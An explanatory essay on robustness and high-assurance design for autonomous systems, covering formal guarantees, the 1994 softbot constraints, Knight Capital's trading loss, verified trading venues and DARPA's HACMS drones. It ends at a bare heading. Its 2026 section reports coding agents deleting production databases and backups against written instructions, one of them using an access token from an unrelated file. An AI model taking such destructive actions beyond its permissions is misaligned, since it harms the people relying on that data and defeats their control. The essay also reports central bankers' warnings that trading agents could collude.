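# Robustness and high-assurance design for autonomous systems, and why society may reject unsafe agents

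## The claim that society will reject unsafe agents, and what a guarantee is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without direct control by a human operator. Driverless cars, programs that trade shares, missile defences that can fire without an operator's order and software agents that run commands on a company's servers all fit this description to some degree. Engineers call such a system robust if it behaves as intended under faults, attacks and unforeseen conditions. High assurance is strong evidence that the system has a stated property. Outsiders must be able to check this evidence, and it must go beyond passing ordinary tests. A system can be robust even if nobody can show that it is, and a large part of the engineering effort goes into producing the evidence.

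One reason people give for that effort is that society may not accept unsafe agents. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, wrote that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers have "some credible means of making them safe". The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not hurt a person or stand by while one comes to harm, and the subtitle is "a call to arms". The prediction appears in the abstract, and they offered no survey, history or economic argument for it. The body of the paper is about planning algorithms.

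Two decades later, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) quoted the line in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* to explain why autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons had prompted interest in high-assurance systems "where strong robustness guarantees can be made". AI Magazine had first printed their paper in 2015, and it was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

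In 1994, Weld and Etzioni were thinking of programs that tidy disks, and asked for a "credible means". In 2015, Russell and colleagues were thinking of cars and weapons, and wanted strong guarantees. These demands differ, because a long, clean operating record might make a car credible without any guarantee, while a very strong proof might convince nobody outside computer science. Getting from the 1994 sentence to the 2015 research programme requires the further premise that only strong guarantees are credible, which neither paper argues for.

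### What would count for and against the claim

Rejection here means any withdrawal of permission or use, such as a ban, a suspended permit, a passenger's refusal to ride, a treaty limit, or a firm's decision to shut down its own program. The definition has to be this wide because "society" includes many actors who may disagree, as when a regulator forbids a service that passengers enjoy. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series supported by the US National Science Foundation, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) expected autonomy to affect different groups unevenly, and the level of assurance that people accept to change as they learn about benefits and risks.

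A "credible means" here is a mechanism or body of evidence that someone other than the builder can examine, and that supports a particular safety property under stated conditions. If "credible" only meant "believed", the claim would be close to true by definition, since people tend to turn away from what they do not trust. A mathematical proof can qualify, as can a good enough operating record. So can a run-time monitor, which is a simple, trusted component that watches a complex one in use and takes over when a limit is about to be crossed, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company's assurances do not qualify, however many people believe them. The stated conditions matter because, as Topcu and colleagues put it, an assurance argument is useful "only in its intended context", and whoever writes it needs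 to be explicit about what it leaves out.

The word "unless" makes a credible means of safety necessary for acceptance but leaves open whether it is sufficient. If a government bans a system despite excellent evidence of its safety, the ban doesn't contradict the 1994 claim, though it weakens the hope that good engineering earns acceptance. The claim would be undermined if people kept using a system for years even though it had no credible means of safety and they knew about its failures. The best support would be a case where a system is withdrawn after a failure because it lacks a safeguard, then allowed back once somebody supplies one. Weld and Etzioni set no date, so a defender can always answer that the rejection is still to come. The fair test is what regulators and users did in the months and years after a failure.

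A weaker version of the claim may be closer to the truth. Topcu and colleagues write that when assurance is missing, development costs rise, adoption slows, insurance becomes unaffordable or impossible to get, or there is a catastrophe. Outright refusal is not prominent on their list. They also warn that governments can stifle innovation by demanding too much assurance.

### Four ways for a system to fail

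Russell and colleagues divided robustness research into four areas, each addressing a different way a system can fail to do what its builders wanted.

Verification means checking that a system was built right. Its strongest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a design or program meets its specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. A prominent example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with such a proof. Applying the method to autonomous systems is difficult because the proof for an ordinary program refers to a machine that the programmer understands completely, while a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. One way around this is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, and to leave the outside world out of the theorem.

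Learning makes verification even harder. Statistical learning theory provides "probably approximately correct" bounds, which guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in what the system has learned is at most ε. But Russell and colleagues point out that most of these bounds assume either training examples drawn independently from a single fixed source or one learner that can observe everything relevant. Even under those assumptions, a meaningful guarantee requires prohibitively large samples.

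Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A program can meet all its formal requirements and still do things that nobody wants. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation by unauthorized people. Verified code removes many of the bugs that attackers exploit, but an attacker can target the assumptions of the proof instead.

Once the system is running, the question of control is "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Human control is a person's ability to understand, direct and stop a system in time to affect the outcome. The person may be in the loop, approving each action, or on the loop, watching and ready to step in. Russell and colleagues saw cars as a good test-bed because a car that drives itself part of the time must return control to a person. Diplomats as well as engineers now dispute how much human control weapons need.

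### The form of a guarantee

Every theorem about an agent's design, as Russell and colleagues describe it, has the same shape. If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In symbols:

φ ⇒ ψ

For a car, φ might include a minimum grip between tyre and road and a maximum error in the distance sensor, and ψ might be that the car never hits the vehicle in front.

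A system can still do harm even if such a theorem is correct and every line of its proof has been checked. This can happen when φ is false. On black ice, for example, the grip is below the minimum. The theorem remains true, because an "if … then" statement applies only when the "if" part holds, but it gives the people in the car no guarantee of safety.

The other way is for the requirement ψ to be wrong. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from the textbook by Russell and Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its container. Its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it, and clean it up again. With 100 grams of dirt in the room, a robot that cleans once and stops scores 100 grams. One that repeats the cycle ten times scores a kilogram, and the room is dirty half the time. No component has failed and no assumption is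 false, but the requirement should have specified a clean floor instead of the quantity of dirt collected.

In a mixed case, meeting the requirement ψ does harm only because the assumption φ has failed. For example, a car might be proven to always brake for an obstacle, on the assumption that whatever its sensor reports as an obstacle is solid. If a plastic bag blows across a motorway, the car makes an emergency stop in fast traffic. It has met its requirement, which would have been harmless had the assumption held.

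If the specification ψ is wrong, more proof will not fix it. Words like "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition of their own, so nobody can prove that meeting ψ leads to a desirable result. Russell and colleagues note that this problem is common in software verification, where people often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

### The softbot and the full disk

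Weld and Etzioni propose a small guarantee of this form. Their agent is a softbot, a program that carries out requests on a computer by issuing commands. In their example, a user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but the user then finds that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without backing them up to tape.

The agent uses classical planning. It starts with a logical description of the current state of the world, a list of possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint.

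With dont-disturb(C), the user names a condition C that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start, and Wⱼ the world after the j-th of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the description on the left logically implies the sentence on the right. Whatever was true at the start has to stay true after every single step. The agent has no duty to repair what was already broken: if C requires that a user's files be private and one of them is readable when the agent starts, the agent may leave it readable. This modesty has a technical payoff. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint at once, so no set of them can be contradictory. With ordinary constraints on behaviour, no general procedure can decide whether a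 set is consistent.

The other constraint, restore(C), is about leaving things tidy. Only the final state Wₙ counts, and the user's goal G takes precedence:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

An agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards, unless the order was to leave one uncompressed. The planner first plans for the goal, then makes a second pass in which it adds clean-up goals and abandons any it cannot reach. A dont-disturb constraint always overrides a direct order, and a direct order always overrides restore.

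For the disk, the user would write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

so that every file must either go on existing or have a copy on tape. The planner now considers the command to delete paper.tex, whose effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file. Before it adds any action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint, using a function called violation. This returns "true" if the effect is bound to break the constraint, "false" if it cannot, and otherwise the condition under which it would. Here the function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). The deletion does damage if the file has no tape copy.

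Any answer other than "false" forces the planner to choose one of four repairs. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start, but this fails because paper.tex exists. If the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can confront the threat by making sure that condition is false when it acts, but deletion is unconditional, so this fails too. It can evade the threat by making the dangerous condition false beforehand. This works here, and the planner adds a subgoal to write paper.tex to tape before deleting it. Or it can refuse the action and look for another way to free space. If there is no tape drive and nothing else to delete, the agent has to turn down the user's order.

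The check takes little computation, which grows with the number of effects of the action multiplied by the length of the constraint. The computation needed for the whole search is harder to predict. Constraints cut off some branches, which can speed the planner up, but they can also push it into much deeper searches, or into one that never ends. So any plan the agent produces is guaranteed to be safe, but the agent may never produce one.

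### The price of the guarantee

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that φ had to include the assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the only cause of change. φ also had to include the assumptions that the agent's actions are indivisible and their effects are fully predictable. Somebody also has to write out every change that each action makes, because the planner does not work out indirect consequences.

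This guarantee can easily fail on a real computer. Suppose the softbot copies paper.tex to tape, a co-author adds two pages to the original, and the softbot then deletes the original. Every constraint holds in the planner's model, but the two new pages are lost.

There are gaps on the ψ side too, because the constraints protect only what somebody thought to write down. Weld and Etzioni could not see how to limit resource use without making the agent examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least. They sketched an agent that would stop people from harming themselves, and guessed that users would find it "extremely annoying". Their last open question, which they considered the most important, was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

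In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) took up part of that challenge. They replaced the assumption that actions are predictable with Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several outcomes, each with its own probability. They defined four types of safety constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, proved that their algorithm enforces them, and reported results from a real deployment. The proof still depends on the model, so φ now includes the claim that the model describes the world well enough.

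### Two deletions in 2026

The softbot of 1994 was a thought experiment, but companies now give agents much like it access to live systems, and some of those agents have deleted things.

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages reservations and customer records for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the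 token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. One command removed the live data and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at the rental firms, which had no record of their bookings.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane on the main points, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that Railway's API carried out deletions at once, with no undo. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the steps for creating a token had not made the choice obvious. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data from its own systems, apparently in full.

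PocketOS had something like a dont-disturb constraint, in the form of written instructions telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But no step compared a command with the rule before the command ran. The 1994 planner cannot add an action to its plan until this check is complete, whereas a language model receives its rule as text and can act against it. Crane drew the same lesson: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

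A proper check might not have saved the data either. Weld and Etzioni's planner, given the constraint that every volume must either exist or have a backup, would have needed a correct description of the delete command to reject it, including the fact that the backups disappear with the volume. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated one in which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own mistake is a reconstruction at best, but if this one is right, the description of the action was wrong, so φ was false as well, and a planner with the same description would have approved the command.

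Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays every deletion through the interface by 48 hours, during which it can be undone. This repair does not depend on the agent knowing anything. Weld and Etzioni observed that tidiness is usually easy to achieve in software because most actions are reversible, and Railway's change makes these deletions reversible too.

In an earlier case, the false assumption was about the initial state. On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website (Fortune, 2026). His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, traces the trouble to Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began to build duplicates.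 During the clean-up he gave the agent an archive from the old machine. The agent unpacked it, replaced the new state file with the old one, and ran the command to destroy everything listed. The old file described the live platform of his teaching site, DataTalks.Club, so the command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots. Amazon found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

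Neither man concluded that people should stop using coding agents. Crane thought that before vendors market agent access to destructive operations, they should provide confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrow powers, and backups stored somewhere else. His demands are a customer's version of the 1994 claim. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and now restricts what it can do. Claude Code may still draft a Terraform plan for him, but he reads each plan and runs every command himself.

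## Knight Capital and the controls on automated trading

Grigorev now reads every plan before he runs it, but a trading firm does not have time to do that. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second. Nobody could have approved them one at a time, so the safeguards on such a program have to be automatic. The law already required American brokers to install them.

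Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the morning's events in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### The eighth server

The program was an order router called SMARS. It took in "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 each. It also had to count the shares bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

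SMARS once used a function called Power Peg, which did its own counting. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, activating Power Peg would start a loop with no way of stopping.

In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" ran the new function on servers with the new code, but ran Power Peg on any server that still had the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work,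 and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Knight received a warning before the market opened on 1 August. At about 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading began to trigger automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's staff had received 97 of these emails by the 9:30 open. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were filled but did not send that information to SMARS. The faulty function processed only 212 small parent orders from customers, but these led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million shares per parent order.

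Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

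### What a hard limit would have cut off

Spread over 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. These are only averages, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order went into a holding account. The firm had set a maximum position of $2 million for this account, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The combined value of the shares bought and sold short reached $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account passed its limit in less than a second.

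The following estimates assume that the position grew steadily and that the loss was proportional to it.

| Hard limit on the combined position | Time before the router stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | about $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | about $7 million |
| $1 billion | just under 7 minutes | about $69 million |
| none | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The estimates for the three limits are probably too high, since Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A $2 million limit might have been too tight for a firm of this size, as it would also have blocked legitimate business. But even a $1 billion limit would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

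A limit like this works even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. So does a second check, which the SEC faulted Knight for lacking: a comparison of the orders that leave the router with the orders that enter it. For every parent order p, the following should always hold:

filled(p) + outstanding(p) ≤ size(p)

Here filled(p) is the number of shares already traded for the order, outstanding(p) is the number in child orders still waiting at an exchange, and size(p) is the number the customer asked for. A small, separate program that blocked any child order violating this inequality would be a run-time monitor. Auto GCAS, which takes the controls from fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground, is another example.

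### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* in November 2010. The rule ended "naked" access, which JD Supra describes as customers trading directly on an exchange under their broker's identification, with no filter in between. It also requires brokers to control the orders they send for themselves.

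The first required control is a credit or capital threshold, which the broker sets. Before sending an order, the broker's system should add the order's value to the positions and orders that the customer or the firm already has, and reject the order if the total exceeds the threshold. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count orders that had not yet traded, so a burst of orders could get through before the total reflected them.

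The broker must also block orders whose price or size is plainly wrong, such as an order for a million shares from someone who meant to type a thousand. It must check orders over a short period as well as one by one, and catch apparent duplicates. Each of Power Peg's child orders might have looked normal by itself, but it was abnormal to send thousands of them for the same small parent order.

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and stops it from sending more. European Union rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have one. The American rule doesn't use the term, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the SMARS router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

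### Why the rule did not prevent the loss

The rule was in force well before August 2012. According to the SEC (2011), three industry associations had asked for more time, especially for the credit and capital checks, and the regulator moved the deadline for some requirements from July to November 2011. That extension had been over for eight months by August 2012.

But the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and the broker is the first to judge whether its own controls qualify. Knight's compliance department concluded that they did. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but it had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Most of the controls acted before orders reached SMARS, so they could check a customer's order but not what the router later did with it. A price cap did apply to child orders, but only if the parent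 had arrived after the market opened, so it did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived earlier.

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions after the trades happened. It issued no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the holding account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

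The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were adequate.

Knight had already had a similar failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated live price quotes from data left over from a weekend test and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. A lack of technology did not cause the later failure, because one trading group already had an automatic stop for certain strategies. The law required a safeguard that would have worked, but the evidence that Knight had one was largely its own incomplete paperwork. Because no outsider had tested that evidence, it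 would not count as a credible means of safety in the sense used here.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. By then its parent company had merged with a rival, Getco.

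### When no single program is at fault

Limits inside each firm can contain a fault at that firm, but the crash of 6 May 2010 did not come from a single faulty machine like Knight's eighth server. US share prices had been falling all day, then plunged in the afternoon. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and it regained much of this within minutes. Passmore (2017), in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms, Progress and Prospects*, put the drop at $1 trillion and attributed such events to the "co-dependence of trading algorithms".

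Investigators from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, attributed a central role to one large sale. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 900. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. If those resales doubled the volume to 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

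Many firms had designed their automated systems to pause in abnormal conditions, and the systems did so as prices fell. Each pause protected a firm but removed a potential buyer, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's sale mattered. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

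Checks on each firm can't rule out such a crash. Suppose 40 firms each have a hard limit of $50 million on sales, and each firm's program sells when the price has fallen by 2%. All 40 can obey their limits and together sell $2 billion of shares in the same minute. A proof that one program is safe would have to assume that other people will keep buying at close to the current price, which is false when the other 39 programs are selling too.

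Exchanges therefore have their own safeguards. A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. In the US today, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the crash did not reach. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market seems to have ended the slide there by giving buyers time to return. Regulators later lowered the market-wide thresholds and added price bands for individual shares.

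A circuit breaker stops trading, but it can't guarantee that there will be buyers when trading resumes, and it may encourage people to sell before it trips. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, when it appeared to be adding to the panic. A market-wide breaker would also have done little to stop Knight, whose purchases and short sales were nearly equal in value and so pushed the overall index in opposite directions.

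### Proving properties of a trading venue

Grant Passmore, who had worked on verifying autopilots, and Denis Ignatovich, who had run a trading desk, founded Aesthetic Integration to bring formal verification to finance. In an interview, *With Denis Ignatovich and Grant Passmore, Co-Founders of Aesthetic Integration*, they traced the idea to the time of the Knight incident. Their best-known example concerns a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display orders publicly. The Swiss bank UBS had paid $14 million to settle SEC complaints about its dark pool, including one about order types it had not disclosed to all clients.

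In *Case Study* (2015), Ignatovich and Passmore took the document in which UBS described the pool to the SEC and translated it into about 800 lines of code for Imandra, their verification software. They then asked whether the rules for ranking orders were transitive. Write above(a, b) if order a ranks above order b. For any three orders a, b and c, a sensible ranking needs

above(a, b) and above(b, c) ⇒ above(a, c)

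The software found a counterexample. In a published notebook on the same rules, Imandra needed 0.042 seconds to produce these three orders to buy, all at the same effective price:

| Order | Kind | Time of arrival | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 1797 | 8,367 |
| 2 | conditional | 1797 | 8,366 |
| 3 | conditional | 1796 | 8,365 |

Order 1 is an ordinary order. Orders 2 and 3 are conditional orders, which are expressions of interest that the pool follows up with an invitation to trade. Order 1 ranks above order 2 because ordinary orders go first when both arrive at the same time. Order 2 ranks above order 3 because the larger of two conditional orders goes first. But order 3 ranks above order 1 because it arrived earlier. The ranking is circular, so a program that uses it to sort orders can give different results depending on which pair it compares first, and customers can't know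 whose order comes next.

In the notebook's example, the best price at which anyone offers to sell is minus 2,437, because nobody had specified that prices must be positive. The UBS rules are still flawed, because the case study contains the same circle at an ordinary price of 10. In another test, the software reported a violation of the requirement that the earlier and better order trade first. The cause was an option that UBS had documented and customers could choose, so the requirement needed an exception.

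Ignatovich and Passmore analysed a written description and had no knowledge of the code UBS ran. They were also selling the software. Imandra has proposed that venues narrow the gap between a filing and the real system by running the verified model on each day's trading data and reporting any difference to the SEC. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) proves a theorem that supports a similar check. In auctions where all trades happen at one price, any two matchings that are both fair and optimal give each order the same trading volume. If an exchange's volumes differ from those of a verified program, the exchange's matching can't be both fair and optimal. The paper includes a test of this kind on real exchange data.

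These proofs cover trading venues, where orders are matched. Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, argue for starting there because no higher-level trading program can be trustworthy if traders can jump the queue at the exchange. Order routers such as SMARS form the layer above the venues, and the algorithms that decide what to buy form the layer above the routers. According to Sketis' *Grant Olney Passmore on Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*, the founders had worked mainly on the bottom layer. Regulation can also be a poor source of specifications. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) points out that regulators' guidelines rarely describe a program completely, and that nobody has shown them to be consistent with one another.

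A proof that Knight's new code was correct would not have saved the firm, because the code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. The false assumption was that all eight servers were running it.

### Why automated trading stayed

American regulators did not ban automated trading after the 2010 crash or Knight's loss. In its order against Knight, the SEC credited the technology with faster execution and some lower costs, and noted that both small investors and institutions rely on it. The harm was also of a kind that people tolerate more easily. Most of the measured loss fell on the firm that made the mistake, and some other traders got better prices, though others got worse ones. Some of the damage was also reversible. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

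WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Andrew Ceresney, then co-director of enforcement at the SEC, argued that brokers must be held to high standards because of the speed of trading and the possible damage. British supervisors take a similar view. Regulation Tomorrow's *Frenemies at the gates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Rebecca Jackson of the Prudential Regulation Authority discussed the growing importance of electronic trading firms and welcomed innovation where banks' risk controls keep pace.

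This history fits Weld and Etzioni's claim reasonably well for single firms. The SEC rejected one practice, naked access, and made automatic checks a condition of trading. The claim fits the market as a whole less well, because investors and regulators have kept automated trading even though they have known since 2010 that programs can interact to produce a crash, and nobody can guarantee that they won't do so again. Circuit breakers are arguably a credible means of limiting a crash, if not of preventing one, but that is a much weaker assurance than the "strong robustness guarantees" that Russell and colleagues had in mind.

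### Trading agents in 2026

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written, but regulators now expect AI agents that devise their own strategies. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, of "deep trading agents" that their human colleagues might not fully understand. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Such collusion doesn't require a secret agreement, since programs that learn from their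 profits may each learn to compete less because doing so earns more.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, focused on herding in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June 2026. She argued that agents which respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of agents trading with one another, to find out which design features cause herding. Breeden suggested the work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown. She thought it unrealistic to expect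 a person to approve everything an agent does.

Some evidence suggests that AI models don't herd, at least when the models differ. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, four two-week contests held by the startup Nof1, in which eight AI systems traded US technology stocks with $10,000 each. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same prompt, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158. The contests were small and informal, and they used models from late 2025. They also gave each model a single account, whereas the danger Breeden described would be greatest if thousands of accounts used the same model.

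St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that professional traders do not expect to hand over to AI agents soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full use agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. This caution is a mild form of rejection that firms have adopted without a ban. However, The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* describes an exchange-traded fund, launched in the summer of 2026, in which an AI agent makes the investment decisions.

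Small investors are moving faster. The trading platform Moomoo began offering agentic trading in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimated that agents could account for about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. In the US, these orders still reach the market through a broker, so rule 15c3-5 applies to them. A broker can cap what each customer's agent buys or sells, but it cannot see how many customers at other brokers are running the same model with similar instructions.

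## HACMS, the drone aircraft built on proved software

Knight Capital's router failed because of the firm's own mistake, but an aircraft that takes orders by radio must also keep working while somebody tries to hijack it. A hijacker will search for an input that the testers never tried, but a proof can cover every input. In 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether proofs would make real vehicles harder to hack. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, obscurity and the lack of a network connection had once protected the computers built into military equipment, but off-the-shelf software and better hacking tools had made them attractive targets.

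### Rebuilding two aircraft

HACMS teams also worked on ground vehicles, but the best-documented results come from a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes how the work went.

The quadcopter began as a commercial model whose software ran as a single block with no security. Over the first 16 months, researchers gave it a new processor and operating system. They also rewrote much of its software, including the flight control and radio code, in Ivory, a programming language that rules out whole classes of memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and could do almost everything the original could, though only about 80% of its GPS navigation between waypoints was finished. The team proved that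 the software was free of memory errors, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The last guarantee doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio.

In the second phase, the team deliberately added a camera application running on Linux, which nobody had verified, because engineers can rarely replace all the software on a real aircraft. To keep the application away from the flight controls, they ran everything on the mission computer on top of seL4, the verified kernel. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records a successful flight with seL4 in July 2015. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

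### What the attackers could not reach

DARPA hired a "red team" of professional security testers to attack the vehicles at the start and after each phase. The red team knew everything about the design but was not allowed to touch the hardware. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the last exercise, in February 2017, when the helicopter came under attack in flight with a safety pilot on board. The seL4 project's website describes a later public challenge.

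| Exercise | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme, both aircraft | Six weeks, all documents and source code | Took over the quadcopter in flight; could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere |
| End of phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, all documents and source code | No break-in |
| End of phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator rights over the Linux system | Destroyed the camera application; could not get out of Linux or disturb the flight |
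| February 2017, helicopter in flight | Malicious software already on board | Compromised some subsystems; the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls |
| DEF CON hacker convention, 2021, quadcopter | An open challenge to those attending | No break-in |

The phase 2 exercise is the most informative because the attackers started with administrator rights, which many real attacks gain only at the end, and the theorems about seL4 predict exactly what they should still be unable to do. But six weeks without a break-in don't prove that a break-in is impossible, and the accounts come from people who ran the programme or built the software. The proof itself is better evidence, and it qualifies as a credible means of safety because the kernel's code and proofs are public and anyone can run the checker on them.

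### How the proof works

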